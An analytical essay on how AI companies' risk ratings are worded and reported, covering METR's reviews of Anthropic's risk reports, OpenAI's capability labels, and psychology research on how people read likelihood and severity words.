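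METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was "very low" if it had considered only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. Some of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic issued its rating.

"METR agrees the risk is very low" and "METR finds the evidence inadequate" are both accurate summaries of the same review, but the first would reassure most readers and the second would worry them. Although METR stated both points in one sentence, a rating is much easier to repeat than a criticism of a survey.

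The August report received two METR reviews with different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low, a summary that would roughly fit the May review too. Reviewers who see only the company's own report can check its reasoning but can't discover an incident the company left out.

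METR had extensive non-public data when it reviewed the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was "low". However, METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. Anthropic had concluded in August that they hadn't, though with less confidence than before.

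METR can agree with the rating and question the conclusion about the threshold without contradicting itself, because Anthropic regards a doubling as a warning of future danger. The threshold still matters because Anthropic plans to have certain security and monitoring measures ready by the time its models reach it. A reader who learned only that both organizations consider the risk "low" would therefore miss their most important disagreement.

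### How commentators described the August change

Five commentators wrote about the move from "very low" to "low" and described what had increased in noticeably different ways.

The headline of Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* emphasizes the increase, while the article explains that the risks are still low, "but not as low" as before. Both are correct, but they leave quite different impressions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) treats the rating as a probability and attaches it to the wrong kind of harm. It contrasts catastrophic harms with "smaller hazards", in which a model tampers with an organization's systems, and reports that the chance of these smaller hazards has risen, but Anthropic's rating concerns tampering that could contribute to a catastrophe.

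| Commentator | What went up |
|---|---|
| Axios | The risk of misalignment |
| SiliconANGLE | The "chance" of "smaller hazards" |
| *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* | The "severity" of the threat |
| The Next Web | The estimate of "catastrophic harm" |
| thezvi | The overall risk |

The word "severity" is a mistake, because Anthropic didn't claim that the possible catastrophes had become more severe. The mistake is easy to make, since a risk rating combines likelihood and severity without showing which of them changed. The Next Web calls the rating a "number", although it changed from one phrase to another.

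Axios and SiliconANGLE attribute the change to the cybersecurity incidents, but leave out Anthropic's view that "very low" was probably still justified. Their readers would naturally conclude that Anthropic had found its models more dangerous. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's view, but considers the revised rating for biological weapons more serious than the one for misalignment.

Small changes in wording can also make it hard to follow a series of ratings in the news. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) gave Anthropic's view of the risk from its models' own actions as "low, but not negligible". The article left out the word "very", which was in the company's risk report that month. A reader who remembered the article would have been surprised to learn in August that the risk had only just risen to "low".

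thezvi disagrees with the rating itself. He thinks that "very low" would be misleading at best in the ordinary sense of the words, that the risk is "definitely at least 'low'", and that he would be inclined to call it "medium". Some of this is a disagreement about the facts, since he found several of the safety arguments weaker than he expected and became somewhat less confident that the risk was low. But he also writes that catastrophic harm in the near term is "clearly still unlikely". If Anthropic and thezvi both had 1 in 200 in mind, one could call it "low" and the other "medium" without disagreeing about anything except the word.

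### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI's labels "High" and "Critical" describe what a model can do, whereas Anthropic's similar-looking ratings describe the risk that remains after safeguards. A model can therefore have "Critical" capabilities and pose a low risk.

A model labeled "Critical" can pose less risk than one labeled "High" if its safeguards are more effective. For example, a "Critical" model might cause 1,000 expected deaths if anyone could use it freely, but safeguards that prevent 99.9% of them would leave one. A "High" model might cause 100 expected deaths if anyone could use it freely, and safeguards that prevent 90% of them would leave ten, or ten times as many as the "Critical" model.

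The words "High" and "Critical" encourage readers to confuse a model's ability with its risk. People often speak of "high risk", so a model rated "High" in biology sounds like a high-risk model. "Critical" suggests an emergency, as in a patient's critical condition, but here it names a level of ability, which a model has even when it is switched off. METR and the American military define "critical" in two other ways.

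OpenAI has also applied these labels as a precaution, when it couldn't rule out that they fit. A precautionary "High" means that the evidence doesn't exclude the capability and that OpenAI has decided to use stronger safeguards. Another model may be rated "High" because it passed every relevant test. Both models need the same safeguards under this policy, but readers can learn much less from the precautionary rating about what the model can do.

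Whether "cannot rule out" applies to a model depends on how likely it must be that the model has the capability. If a 1% chance is enough, the phrase will apply to many advanced models, and if the chance must be at least 30%, it will apply to far fewer. Whether the phrase applies also depends on how thoroughly the company has tested the model, because a company that ran no tests could rule out nothing. After inconclusive tests, "We found no proof that the model can do this" and "We cannot rule out that the model can do this" may both be true, although the first sounds reassuring and the second sounds like a warning.

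The phrase "cannot rule out" has the advantage over Anthropic's "low" of keeping the uncertainty visible. In August, Axios reported in half a sentence that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", and readers could see that OpenAI wasn't sure. They needed a separate explanation to learn that Anthropic had raised its rating because of uncertainty.

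At the time of the August statement, OpenAI did not know whether GPT-6 Astra had the capability. In September, it said that the model did have it and met the threshold. Both statements use the word "critical", so someone who remembered only that word might miss the change. Neither statement is a rating of the remaining risk, which also depends on who can use the model and how well its safeguards work.

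## How people rank risk words and turn them into numbers

Researchers have tried to measure how people interpret undefined risk words, usually by asking them to rank the words or turn them into percentages. The studies below are about weather, medicine and natural disasters, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

### Ranking severity words

In *Evolution of natural disaster terminologies*, Caldera and Wirasinghe (2024) asked people to rank five words, listed alphabetically, from least to most severe with no ties: calamity, cataclysm, catastrophe, disaster and emergency. The first of their two online surveys ran from 2015 to 2020 and did not define the words. It drew 1,170 responses, but only 624 people ranked all five words. Many of the others skipped "calamity" or "cataclysm".

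The 624 respondents ranked "emergency" lowest, followed by "calamity" and then "disaster". "Catastrophe" and "cataclysm" shared the top level because their rankings did not differ reliably. North American and Asian respondents, analysed separately, also did not distinguish "calamity" from "disaster".

Caldera and Wirasinghe conclude that people share an order of severity and don't use the words at random. Their test shows only whether people agree more than they would by chance, and with 624 people even weak agreement would pass it. They also left out everyone who skipped a word, which may have made agreement look stronger, since those people were probably the least sure what the words meant.

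In the second survey, which ran from September 2020 to June 2021, respondents saw the Oxford dictionary's definitions. They distinguished fewer levels, putting "emergency" and "calamity" on the lower of two and the other three words on the upper. Asian respondents even put "emergency" on the same level as "catastrophe". Caldera and Wirasinghe think the definitions confused people, but they may instead have persuaded people that the words are near-synonyms. The definitions may also have had little effect, since the second survey took place during the Covid-19 pandemic and people weren't randomly assigned to the two surveys. Both surveys recruited partly through professional networks and disaster conferences, so the respondents weren't typical readers.

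The first survey is some evidence that "catastrophe" sounds worse than "disaster" to people who haven't been given a definition. But a ranking doesn't show how much worse. Someone who thinks a catastrophe kills twice as many people as a disaster gives the same ranking as someone who thinks it kills a thousand times as many. The survey also left out "severe", "serious" and "significant", so it doesn't show whether most people would rank OpenAI's "severe harm" below California's "catastrophic risk".

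### Likelihood words as percentages

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 studies of how the public understands likelihood words in health information. In 24 of them, researchers asked people to turn the words into numbers. The table gives the pooled averages for some of the words. The last column shows the lowest and highest individual answers, where studies reported them.

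| Word | Average | Lowest and highest study average | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7% to 21% | 0% to 80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13% to 27% | 0% to 85% |
| Possible | 43% | 37% to 62% | Not reported |
| Common | 59% | 34% to 71% | 10% to 100% |
| Very common | 60% | 39% to 72% | 5% to 100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66% to 94% | Not reported |
| Very likely | 84% | 75% to 93% | 20% to 100% |

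The averages are in a sensible order, although adding "very" to "common" makes almost no difference. Individual answers overlap so much that one person's "rare" can mean a higher probability than another's "common". The most extreme answers exaggerate the usual disagreement, because they come from only four studies and a single careless answer can widen a range. Study averages are harder to distort, but the highest average for "rare" is still three times the lowest.

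According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several literature reviews suggest that each reader interprets probability words fairly consistently. Someone who takes "likely" to mean at least 75%, for example, will tend to do so again. Other researchers dispute this, because the same person can read a word differently in a different context.

Words for small probabilities cause the most confusion. The European Commission's guidelines for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects that affect between 0.01% and 0.1% of patients. The average member of the public takes the word to mean about 10%, at least 100 times the guidelines' figure. Partly because of problems like this, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (*Verbal probabilities*, 2019) tested ways of printing numbers beside the words.

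Experts don't share a vocabulary for likelihood. Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks*, asked 49 ear, nose and throat surgeons which likelihood expressions they use with patients. The surgeons listed 84, and 56 of these came from only one surgeon each. Harris and colleagues also asked surgeons and members of the public to give percentages for the ten most common expressions. The public's percentages were higher than the surgeons' and varied more.

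Harris and colleagues wanted to build a standard vocabulary from the public's own words. They asked people to name ten probabilities of the kind that matter in surgery, most of them low, but people typically couldn't think of a separate expression for each. The researchers gave up on the vocabulary and advise against using words alone when probabilities are low but very different from each other. The probabilities of AI catastrophes fit that description. Most people would probably call both 0.01% and 0.35%, the ends of the forecasting tournaments' range for 2030, "very unlikely", although the second is 35 times the first.

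"High" can also mean a lower probability than it suggests. In a 2020 study that Harris and colleagues describe, anaesthetists and surgeons gave percentages for a "high" risk of complications after an operation. The middle half of their answers ran from 10% to 40%, and for "very high" from 20% to 50%. So a doctor can call the risk very high and still expect the patient to avoid complications. That makes sense if "high risk" also reflects how severe the complications would be, as a risk rating does. But a patient who thinks it refers only to likelihood will expect to have complications.

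### The severity effect

The seriousness of an outcome can also change how people read a likelihood word. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), Weber and Hilton separated this effect from that of base rates, which are how often things happen in general, such as the share of people who get skin cancer.

In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, Patt and Schrag describe one of Weber and Hilton's experiments. Participants imagined a doctor using a phrase such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer, and estimated the probability the doctor had in mind. They initially gave lower numbers for more serious conditions, probably because people assume that serious illnesses are rarer. After Weber and Hilton told them that all the conditions were equally common, their estimates rose with the seriousness of the condition,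 which is the severity effect. But the estimates fell for life-threatening conditions, so the worst outcomes didn't get the highest numbers.

In 2003, Patt and Schrag ran a similar test with 152 science students in Boston. Half of the students read a weather report. Some read that a devastating hurricane was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" to hit the city, and others read the same phrase about September snow flurries. They most often took the phrase to mean a 1–10% chance for the hurricane and a 10–33% chance for the snow. The other half played forecasters who knew that the chance was 10% and had to choose a word for it. They tended to choose words that implied a higher chance for the hurricane than for the snow. Patt and Schrag saw a "reassuring symmetry" in these results, because forecasters exaggerate the chance of severe events and audiences allow for this.

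However, hurricanes and snow flurries differ in how often people expect them as well as in how much damage they do. The students may have given the hurricane a lower number because they thought it was rarer. In that case, the experiment repeats the first stage of Weber and Hilton's work, before they equalized the base rates, and provides little evidence about the effect of severity.

Harris and Corner dealt with this problem in three 2011 studies by changing the consequences of an event but not the event itself. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, describe one scenario, in which a rise in sea level around an island is "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". In one version the rise would make the island disappear, and in the other high cliffs protect it. People gave the phrase a higher probability when the island would disappear.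 Patt and Schrag had used the same phrase but found the opposite result. Since both versions describe the same rise in sea level, its base rate can't explain the difference.

The pooled health studies don't show a severity effect. On average, participants took "rare" to mean a probability of 10.1% for severe events and 14.1% for mild ones, and "common" to mean 43.1% and 50.5%. Each average comes from only three studies, and the confidence intervals overlap for both words. Still, lower estimates for severe events are what one would expect if people assume that severe side effects are rarer and nobody tells them otherwise. The severity effect therefore seems to be real but easy to hide. It appears when researchers hold the base rate constant, which writers of ordinary leaflets and risk reports don't do.

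### Why a worse outcome can sound more likely

Base rates strongly affect how people read likelihood words. For example, Patt and Schrag say that people take a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid. Base rates also affect how people read numbers. In another experiment they describe, people learned that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. Those who thought the trip was to Calcutta described the chance in stronger words than those who thought it was to Honolulu, and later remembered a higher number. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* reports a large effect for words like "possible" and for stronger words. These findings do not explain the island result.

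A second explanation is that people lean towards the safer mistake. Underestimating the chance of a disaster is usually worse than overestimating it, because people who underestimate it may fail to prepare. Suppose a reader thinks that "unlikely" could mean anything from 5% to 30%, with every value equally plausible. If errors in both directions are equally bad, the best guess is the midpoint, 17.5%. If each percentage point too low is four times as bad as each point too high, the best guess is 25%, which has an 80% chance of being high enough. The vagueness of the word lets the reader choose the higher number without being irrational or learning anything new about the event.

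The third explanation is politeness. People often say "possibly" to soften bad news that they are fairly sure of, as in "you're possibly mistaken". Bonnefon and Villejoubert tested whether this could explain the severity effect in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006). They asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would "possibly" go deaf. The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. The best-matching probability averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness.

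Participants then said whether the doctor had used the word because he wasn't sure or because he wanted to be tactful. Only 17% thought he was being tactful about insomnia, but 60% thought so about deafness. Those who suspected tact gave higher numbers for both conditions:

| Condition | Doctor is unsure | Doctor is being tactful |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 57% | 71% |
| Deafness | 55% | 74% |

The increase in people who suspected tact is enough to raise the average by about seven points, close to the eight-point difference between insomnia and deafness. Severity had no effect among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions, whose averages were 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

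This fits the politeness explanation very well but doesn't prove it, because participants gave their numbers before they explained the doctor's motive. Someone who had already decided that deafness was probable might have concluded that the doctor was breaking the news gently. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also excluded 131 people who considered insomnia worse news than deafness, which made the results clearer but removed answers that might have been interesting.

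Politeness also doesn't explain the island example well. A description of sea levels tells the reader nothing embarrassing or painful about himself, so there is little reason to soften it. The consequences of mistakes explain that example more easily, while politeness probably matters more when a doctor speaks to a patient.

### When forecasters choose the category

If people fear underestimating a disaster, that fear should affect those who write warnings as well as those who read them. Liefgreen and colleagues tested this with 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia, in a pilot study and a larger main study. Participants learned the numerical probability of some impact, such as damage from heavy rain, and issued a warning by clicking one cell of a grid. The rows showed four categories of likelihood, from "very low" to "high", and the columns showed four categories of severity, from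 "minimal" to "severe".

The grid had separate columns for severity, so forecasters could stress how bad a storm might be without choosing a higher row for likelihood. If they had treated severity and likelihood as independent, they should have chosen the same row for the same probability, whatever the damage. In several countries, though, forecasters chose higher rows for worse impacts.

| Country | Pilot study | Main study | Share with higher likelihood ratings for severe impacts, main study |
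|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | No effect (113 people) | Effect (84 people) | 61% |
| Malaysia | Not included | No effect (23 people) | 52% |
| Philippines | Effect (37 people) | No effect (32 people) | 47% |
| Vietnam | Not included | Effect (74 people) | 79% |

The results for Indonesia and the Philippines reversed between the two studies, so they don't point to a stable difference between the countries. Liefgreen and colleagues suggest that the effect may not have appeared in Malaysia and the Philippines because participants there didn't take the survey in their first language. Small samples may be another reason.

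In all four countries, forecasters who judged an impact to be more severe tended to choose a higher likelihood. This makes the effect look more general, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers controlled the impacts but not how severe forecasters thought they were. Base rates could also explain part of the result. Severe impacts are rarer than minor ones, so a 40% chance of a severe flood is far above normal, and a forecaster might reasonably call it "high".

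Most forecasters didn't endorse what they had done. When Liefgreen and colleagues showed them two ways of issuing warnings, only 17% to 32%, depending on the country, preferred the one that raised the likelihood for severe impacts. Forecasters' preferences were also unrelated to how often they had done this themselves. An AI company's staff could likewise agree that likelihood and severity are separate and still mix them in a report.

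The forecasters also did the reverse task, turning finished warnings into percentages. Again they tended to give higher numbers for severe impacts, most clearly in Indonesia and Vietnam. This contradicts Patt and Schrag's reassuring symmetry. If writers choose a stronger word for a severe event and readers take that word to mean a higher probability than usual, the two exaggerations add up.

Liefgreen and colleagues point out that a forecaster deciding whether to issue a red warning may prefer to understate the likelihood rather than exaggerate it, because red warnings are expensive and disruptive. An AI company may be in a similar position when a higher risk rating would delay a launch.

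### What "possible" and "unlikely" draw attention to

Two expressions can stand for nearly the same probability and still leave different impressions. In a small test with 43 Norwegian students, reported in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013), "possible" averaged 52.6% and "not certain" 48.1%. But people follow "it is possible that the horse will win" with a reason it might win, such as its excellent shape, and "it is not certain that the horse will win" with a reason it might not, such as a recent injury.

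Psychologists call this difference directionality. Positive phrases, such as "possible" and "a chance", draw attention to the outcome happening and to reasons why it might. Negative phrases, such as "unlikely" and "not certain", draw attention to it not happening. A speaker's choice of phrase can therefore imply advice. Someone who calls the horse's victory possible seems to recommend a bet, and someone who calls it uncertain seems to advise against one, even if both think the chance is 50%.

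Directionality shows that a likelihood word can do more than stand for a probability. It is distinct from expressive meaning, since a calm speaker can use either kind of word. The two statements about an inconclusive test, that a company "cannot rule out" a capability and that it "found no proof" of one, differ in much the same way as the two kinds of word.

A likelihood word can also change how large an outcome people imagine. Juanchich and colleagues showed 50 people a chart of how long laptop batteries lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and two similar charts about other products. The participants completed sentences such as "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours." Roughly three-quarters chose the highest value, although very few batteries lasted that long. For "certain", a similar share chose the lowest. In this use, "possible" means something like "up to" and "certain" something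 like "at least". By analogy, "It is possible that the attack will kill 1,000 people" may suggest that 1,000 is near the worst case, rather than that the chance is about 50%.

*Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* explains that when people choose an outcome to go with the word "unlikely", they most often pick one that has never occurred. For example, they tend to call an exam grade "improbable" if no student got it, rather than if a few did. Yet when people turn "unlikely" into a percentage, the average is about 18%. How people interpret the word can therefore depend on which question they are asked.

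### "Unlikely to cause catastrophic harm"

None of the experiments above used a sentence about AI, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. If a company writes that its model is "unlikely to cause catastrophic harm", the experiments suggest that "catastrophic", which describes severity, may also change the probability that readers take "unlikely" to mean, though not always in the same direction.

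The island experiment suggests a higher number, because a reader who fears underestimating a catastrophe will lean towards the upper end of what "unlikely" can mean. Distrust could also raise the number. A company has a reason to make its product sound safe, though not to spare the reader's feelings as a doctor might, so a reader may suspect that "unlikely" understates the risk.

Readers could assign a lower probability to "unlikely" when it describes a catastrophe, because most people assume that catastrophes are rare and AI has no long record that could correct this assumption. "Unlikely" is also a negative term, so it draws attention to the catastrophe not happening. "It is possible that the model will cause catastrophic harm" could describe the same probability, but it would probably worry readers more and give them less reason to think the company considers the model safe.

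These experiments also differ from a change of label. Harris and Corner changed what would happen to the island, whereas a company that replaces "catastrophic" with "severe" may be describing the same outcome. The new word can affect how people read "unlikely" only if they infer from it that the outcome is less bad, and readers who know the number of expected deaths have less reason to do that.

Even then, the likelihood word would probably matter less than the severity word. Suppose that "catastrophic" makes a reader imagine 10,000 deaths at a probability of 20%, while "severe" makes her imagine 1,000 deaths at 17%. The expected deaths fall from 2,000 to 170, nearly a twelvefold drop. The lower death toll accounts for a factor of ten, and the lower probability for less than a factor of 1.2.

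Differences between readers may also matter more than the severity effect. In Bonnefon and Villejoubert's study, changing the condition from insomnia to deafness raised the average reading of "possibly" by eight points, but the standard deviation between people was more than 30 points for either condition. Two officials' readings of the same sentence about a model could easily differ by more than either reading would shift if the company changed the severity word.

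## Experiments that change the label and keep the facts

Unlike the island experiment, a test of a word like "catastrophic" has to leave the danger alone and change only its name.

A test of a word's effect needs to give all readers the same facts, change only that word, assign the versions at random and measure a judgment, such as a rating from 1 to 7. Random assignment matters because people otherwise choose what they read. Those who follow news about a "climate crisis" are probably more worried than those who follow news about "climate change", even if the wording has no effect.

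Keeping the facts identical is difficult. The researcher should state the death toll or ask participants to estimate it, and should also give everyone the same rating question, because a group rating "this catastrophe" and a group rating "this incident" are answering different questions.

For a finding of no difference to be informative, the sample must also have been large enough to detect one, and the participants must have noticed the word. *Passive victim*, a study of labels such as "victim" and "survivor", mentions an earlier experiment in which only 64.6% of participants correctly remembered the label. If the same share noticed a word that raised their ratings by half a point, and the word had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be about a third of a point.

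### A diagnosis and a tobacco warning

Smith, Cvejic and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of alternative terminology for depression on help‐seeking intention*, asked 676 Australians to imagine the same scenario, in which they felt exhausted by work, slept badly, drank to switch off and went to see a doctor. Depending on the group, the doctor called this "depression", "burnout" or "functional impairment syndrome", a name the researchers made up, or didn't name it at all.

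| Doctor's label | Seriousness (1–7) | Worry (1–7) | Intention to seek help (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 5.54 | 5.00 | 3.69 |
| Burnout | 5.08 | 4.86 | 3.40 |
| Functional impairment syndrome | 4.89 | 4.88 | 3.52 |
| No label | 5.06 | 4.98 | 3.58 |

People who read the label "depression" rated the condition 0.48 points more serious than people who read no label (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.74), a small to moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. The labels made no reliable difference to worry, stigma or the intention to seek help, although people were more willing to talk to their boss about "depression" than about "burnout" (3.31 against 2.91 out of 5).

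The experiment changed more than the label, though. "Depression" and "burnout" are different conditions to many people, and a doctor's diagnosis is itself information about the patient. The questions also varied with the label, so one group rated whether "having depression" would be serious, while the group with no label rated "being in this situation". The worry question varied in the same way and showed no effect, so changing the wording doesn't always change the answers, but it may have contributed to the difference in seriousness ratings.

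The doctor also recommended either a "clinical psychologist" or a "mind coach". Intention to seek help averaged 3.77 for the psychologist and 3.34 for the coach. People were evidently willing to change their plans, but here the two terms described different kinds of helper.

A test of warnings on snus, a moist smokeless tobacco, comes closer to changing just one word. Until 2016 the European Union warned that snus "can damage your health", and then it removed "can" to make the warning stronger. Nilsen, Friborg and colleagues (2018), in *Textual health warning labels on snus (Swedish moist snuff)*, tested the old and new versions, along with others, on Norwegians in two online experiments.

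In their first experiment, with 196 people, removing "can" raised the perceived risk from ten years of use from 4.37 to 4.94 on a 7-point scale that combined likelihood and severity. The perceived risk from one year of use rose only from 3.75 to 4.00, which could easily be chance. The ten-year result is also fragile, because its p-value of 0.034 misses the stricter threshold of 0.025 that statisticians often use for two comparisons.

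In the second experiment, with 423 people, the average rating on a 9-point scale was almost the same with "can" (6.00) as without it (6.03). But the experiment had only a 17% chance of detecting differences as small as those it observed among its five groups. Going by the final ratings alone, removing "can" could raise or lower the average by up to about half a point, so the two experiments don't clearly contradict each other.

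Even a reliable effect wouldn't have shown that people respond to tone, because "damages your health" is a stronger claim than "can damage your health". A reader who thinks the risk is higher after reading the stronger claim is responding to its meaning.

At the end of the second experiment, participants saw all four warnings together and chose the most alarming. 73% chose "causes cancer" and 17% chose the version without "can". But earlier, when each participant had seen only one warning, the average risk rating was 6.22 for the cancer warning and 6.01 for the other three, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. People may therefore agree on which of two words sounds worse even if neither has much effect when read alone. The survey that ranked "catastrophe" above "disaster" has this limitation, because most readers of a risk report see only one of the words, though someone who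 compares it with last year's report sees both.

A stronger warning doesn't necessarily make people better informed. Eight experts from the Norwegian Directorate of Health rated the harm from snus at 3.38 on the 9-point scale, while the public's average before seeing any warning was 5.86. If the new warning had raised the public's rating, as the EU hoped, it would have moved it further from the experts' rating.

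### "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency"

In 2019, *The Guardian* told its journalists to prefer "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" to "climate change". *From “Climate Change” to “Climate Crisis”?* quotes the newspaper's editor, Katharine Viner, who thought the old term "sounds rather passive and gentle". Researchers have since tested these terms on thousands of people and have mostly not found the effect campaigners hoped for.

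According to Grist, Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, showed more than 2,300 people fake Twitter-style news posts that said either "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". Some posts were about threats such as wildfires and others about responses such as new state climate plans. The choice of term had no effect on people's emotions, their support for climate policy or their belief that action could help. But "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and newsworthy than "climate change" did.

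People who read posts about the effects of climate change felt more fear and less hope than people who read posts about action against it. The questions could therefore detect differences in emotion, which makes the lack of an effect from the terms more convincing.

Feldman told Grist that people may not notice the terms any more. Grist cites a report that found the use of "climate crisis" had grown 20-fold since 2018 and "climate emergency" 76-fold. The posts were also very short, and Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) points out that the survey didn't measure the effects of long-term exposure, which could build support for action or make people stop paying attention.

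Other large studies also found little or no effect. In *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?* (2024), Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra randomly assigned 5,137 Americans to one of five terms. "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" didn't make the problem seem more urgent than "climate change" or "global warming" did, and people rated them as less familiar and less concerning. "Climate justice" was the least familiar and least concerning. People who didn't know a term were generally less likely to express concern or support for action, so an unfamiliar strong word may have less effect than a familiar mild one.

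*Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (Goldwert, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared ten climate terms, including "global boiling". In two experiments with more than 6,000 people, the first in 63 countries and the second in the United States, the term used did not affect people's willingness to act. About 74% were willing in the first experiment and 57% in the second, so a stronger term could still have persuaded many more people in the United States. *Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action* (Young, 2025) reports that the term also had no effect in the American experiment on concern or on support for policies such as carbon taxes.

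*Comparing the effects of climate change labelling* (Hung and Bayrak, 2020) surveyed 1,892 people in Taiwan by telephone and found no reliable difference between "climate crisis" and "climate change" on any of 13 questions. Average worry, for example, was 4.07 for "crisis" and 4.05 for "change". With more than 900 people in each group, the survey would probably have detected a difference as small as 0.15 points, so it is much stronger evidence of no effect than the second snus experiment.

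Hung and Bayrak did find some effects in smaller groups. Women were slightly more willing to reduce their own impact when they heard "crisis" (4.42 against 4.31), while men reported talking about the subject less. They report eight "significant" results, but with 130 comparisons (ten groups by 13 questions), chance alone would produce six or seven at the usual 5% level. Four of the eight also pass a stricter 1% test, where chance would produce one or two, so some of these effects may be real. However, two of those four come from fewer than 60 people with individualistic values.

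The wording of the questions could explain some of these results. The survey asked one group how often they talked to friends about "climate change" and the other how often they talked about "the climate crisis". Someone who often discusses the climate but thinks "crisis" is an exaggeration could honestly give a lower answer to the second question.

Older research on climate terms suggests that label effects can disappear. ScienceBlog's *It's all in a name* reports an experiment by Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz with 2,267 Americans, in which more people believed in "climate change" than in "global warming". According to the headline of a 2020 article in The Psychologist, *Researchers once found that people believe in "climate change"*, the choice of word no longer seemed to matter. The two terms also differ in descriptive meaning, since someone can accept that the climate is changing but doubt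 that it is getting warmer.

People were more likely to believe in the problem when it was called "climate change", but in a national experiment by the Center for Climate Change Communication (2014), "global warming" was associated with greater emotional engagement and more support for action. A term that makes a problem easier to believe in may therefore do less to make people care about it.

### Severity, emotion, credibility and action

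After a deadly spring for tornadoes in 2011, the US National Weather Service wrote new tornado warnings with more frightening language. Perreault, Houston and Wilkins found in *Does Scary Matter?* that the new warnings didn't change what people intended to do and that people considered the regular ones more credible. The new warnings also gave more specific directions, so the frightening words may not be the reason for their lower credibility.

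The table separates the results by outcome. Each entry describes the effect of the stronger term, and a dash means there is no comparable result.

| Study and stronger term | Perceived risk | Emotion or concern | Credibility | Action or support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, "depression" | Higher | No change | – | No change in seeking help |
| Nilsen and colleagues, "damages" | Higher in one of three comparisons | – | – | – |
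| Hung and Bayrak, "climate crisis" | No change | No change | – | No change |
| Feldman and Hart, "climate emergency" | – | No change | Slightly lower | No change |
| Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, "crisis" and "emergency" | No added urgency | Somewhat lower | – | Little change |
| Goldwert and colleagues, various climate terms | – | No change | – | No change |
| Perreault and colleagues, frightening tornado warnings | – | – | Lower | No change |

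The stronger terms mostly didn't make people more willing to act, with two exceptions. Women in Taiwan were slightly more willing to reduce their own impact when they heard "crisis", and "depression" made people more willing to talk to their boss than "burnout" did. Most of the studies measured intentions rather than behaviour. Real behaviour would probably have changed even less, because people usually find it easier to say they will act than to do it.

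The climate results might understate how much a word can affect judgments about a newer subject. Most people already have an opinion about the climate, and one word in a short text is unlikely to change it. Fewer people have a settled opinion about whether an AI model could help someone make a nerve agent.

### "Smashed" and "caused"

Larger effects appear when people are unsure of the facts. In a 1974 study, Loftus and Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going, varying the verb that described the crash. *Visual memory* gives the average estimates as 41 miles per hour for "smashed", 39 for "collided", 38 for "bumped", 34 for "hit" and 32 for "contacted".

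That is a difference of nearly 30% between the strongest and weakest verbs. But according to Early Years TV's *Loftus and Palmer 1974 Car Crash Experiment*, the experiment had only 45 participants, or about nine for each verb. Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment with 150 people. A week after seeing a crash, people who had read "smashed" were more likely to remember broken glass, though the film showed none, according to Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)*.

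There is little replication evidence for this well-known study. FORRT's *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only one attempt, which failed. Goldschmied and colleagues (2017) used collisions in sport instead of car crashes in that attempt, so the failure may mean that the effect doesn't extend to sport. *Prototype Effect and the Persuasiveness of Generalizations* cites later work by MacLin as a successful replication. Zwaan's *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* describes a new project to repeat the study.

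If the effect is real, it comes more from what the verb describes than from its tone. Participants had to estimate a speed, and "smashed" describes a more violent collision than "hit". Two proposed explanations don't require anyone to feel more alarmed. Loftus and Palmer suggested that the verb may bias the answers of people who are unsure. *Prototype Effect* proposes instead that "smashed" brings a typical smash to mind and that people estimate the speed of that typical smash.

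Hauser and Schwarz (2023) review experiments on words that seem neutral but usually appear with words for good or bad things. Linguists call this tendency semantic prosody. People rate "cause" as neutral, at 5.13 on a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant). But in everyday English it is often followed by "problems", "death" or "damage", while "produce" has no such pattern.

In one experiment, 405 people read that a substance either "causes" or "produces" "endocrination of abdominal lipid tissue", an invented medical outcome. Of those who read "causes", 72.9% thought that endocrination was bad, compared with 48.5% of those who read "produces". The effect is large, but participants had almost no other information on which to base their judgment.

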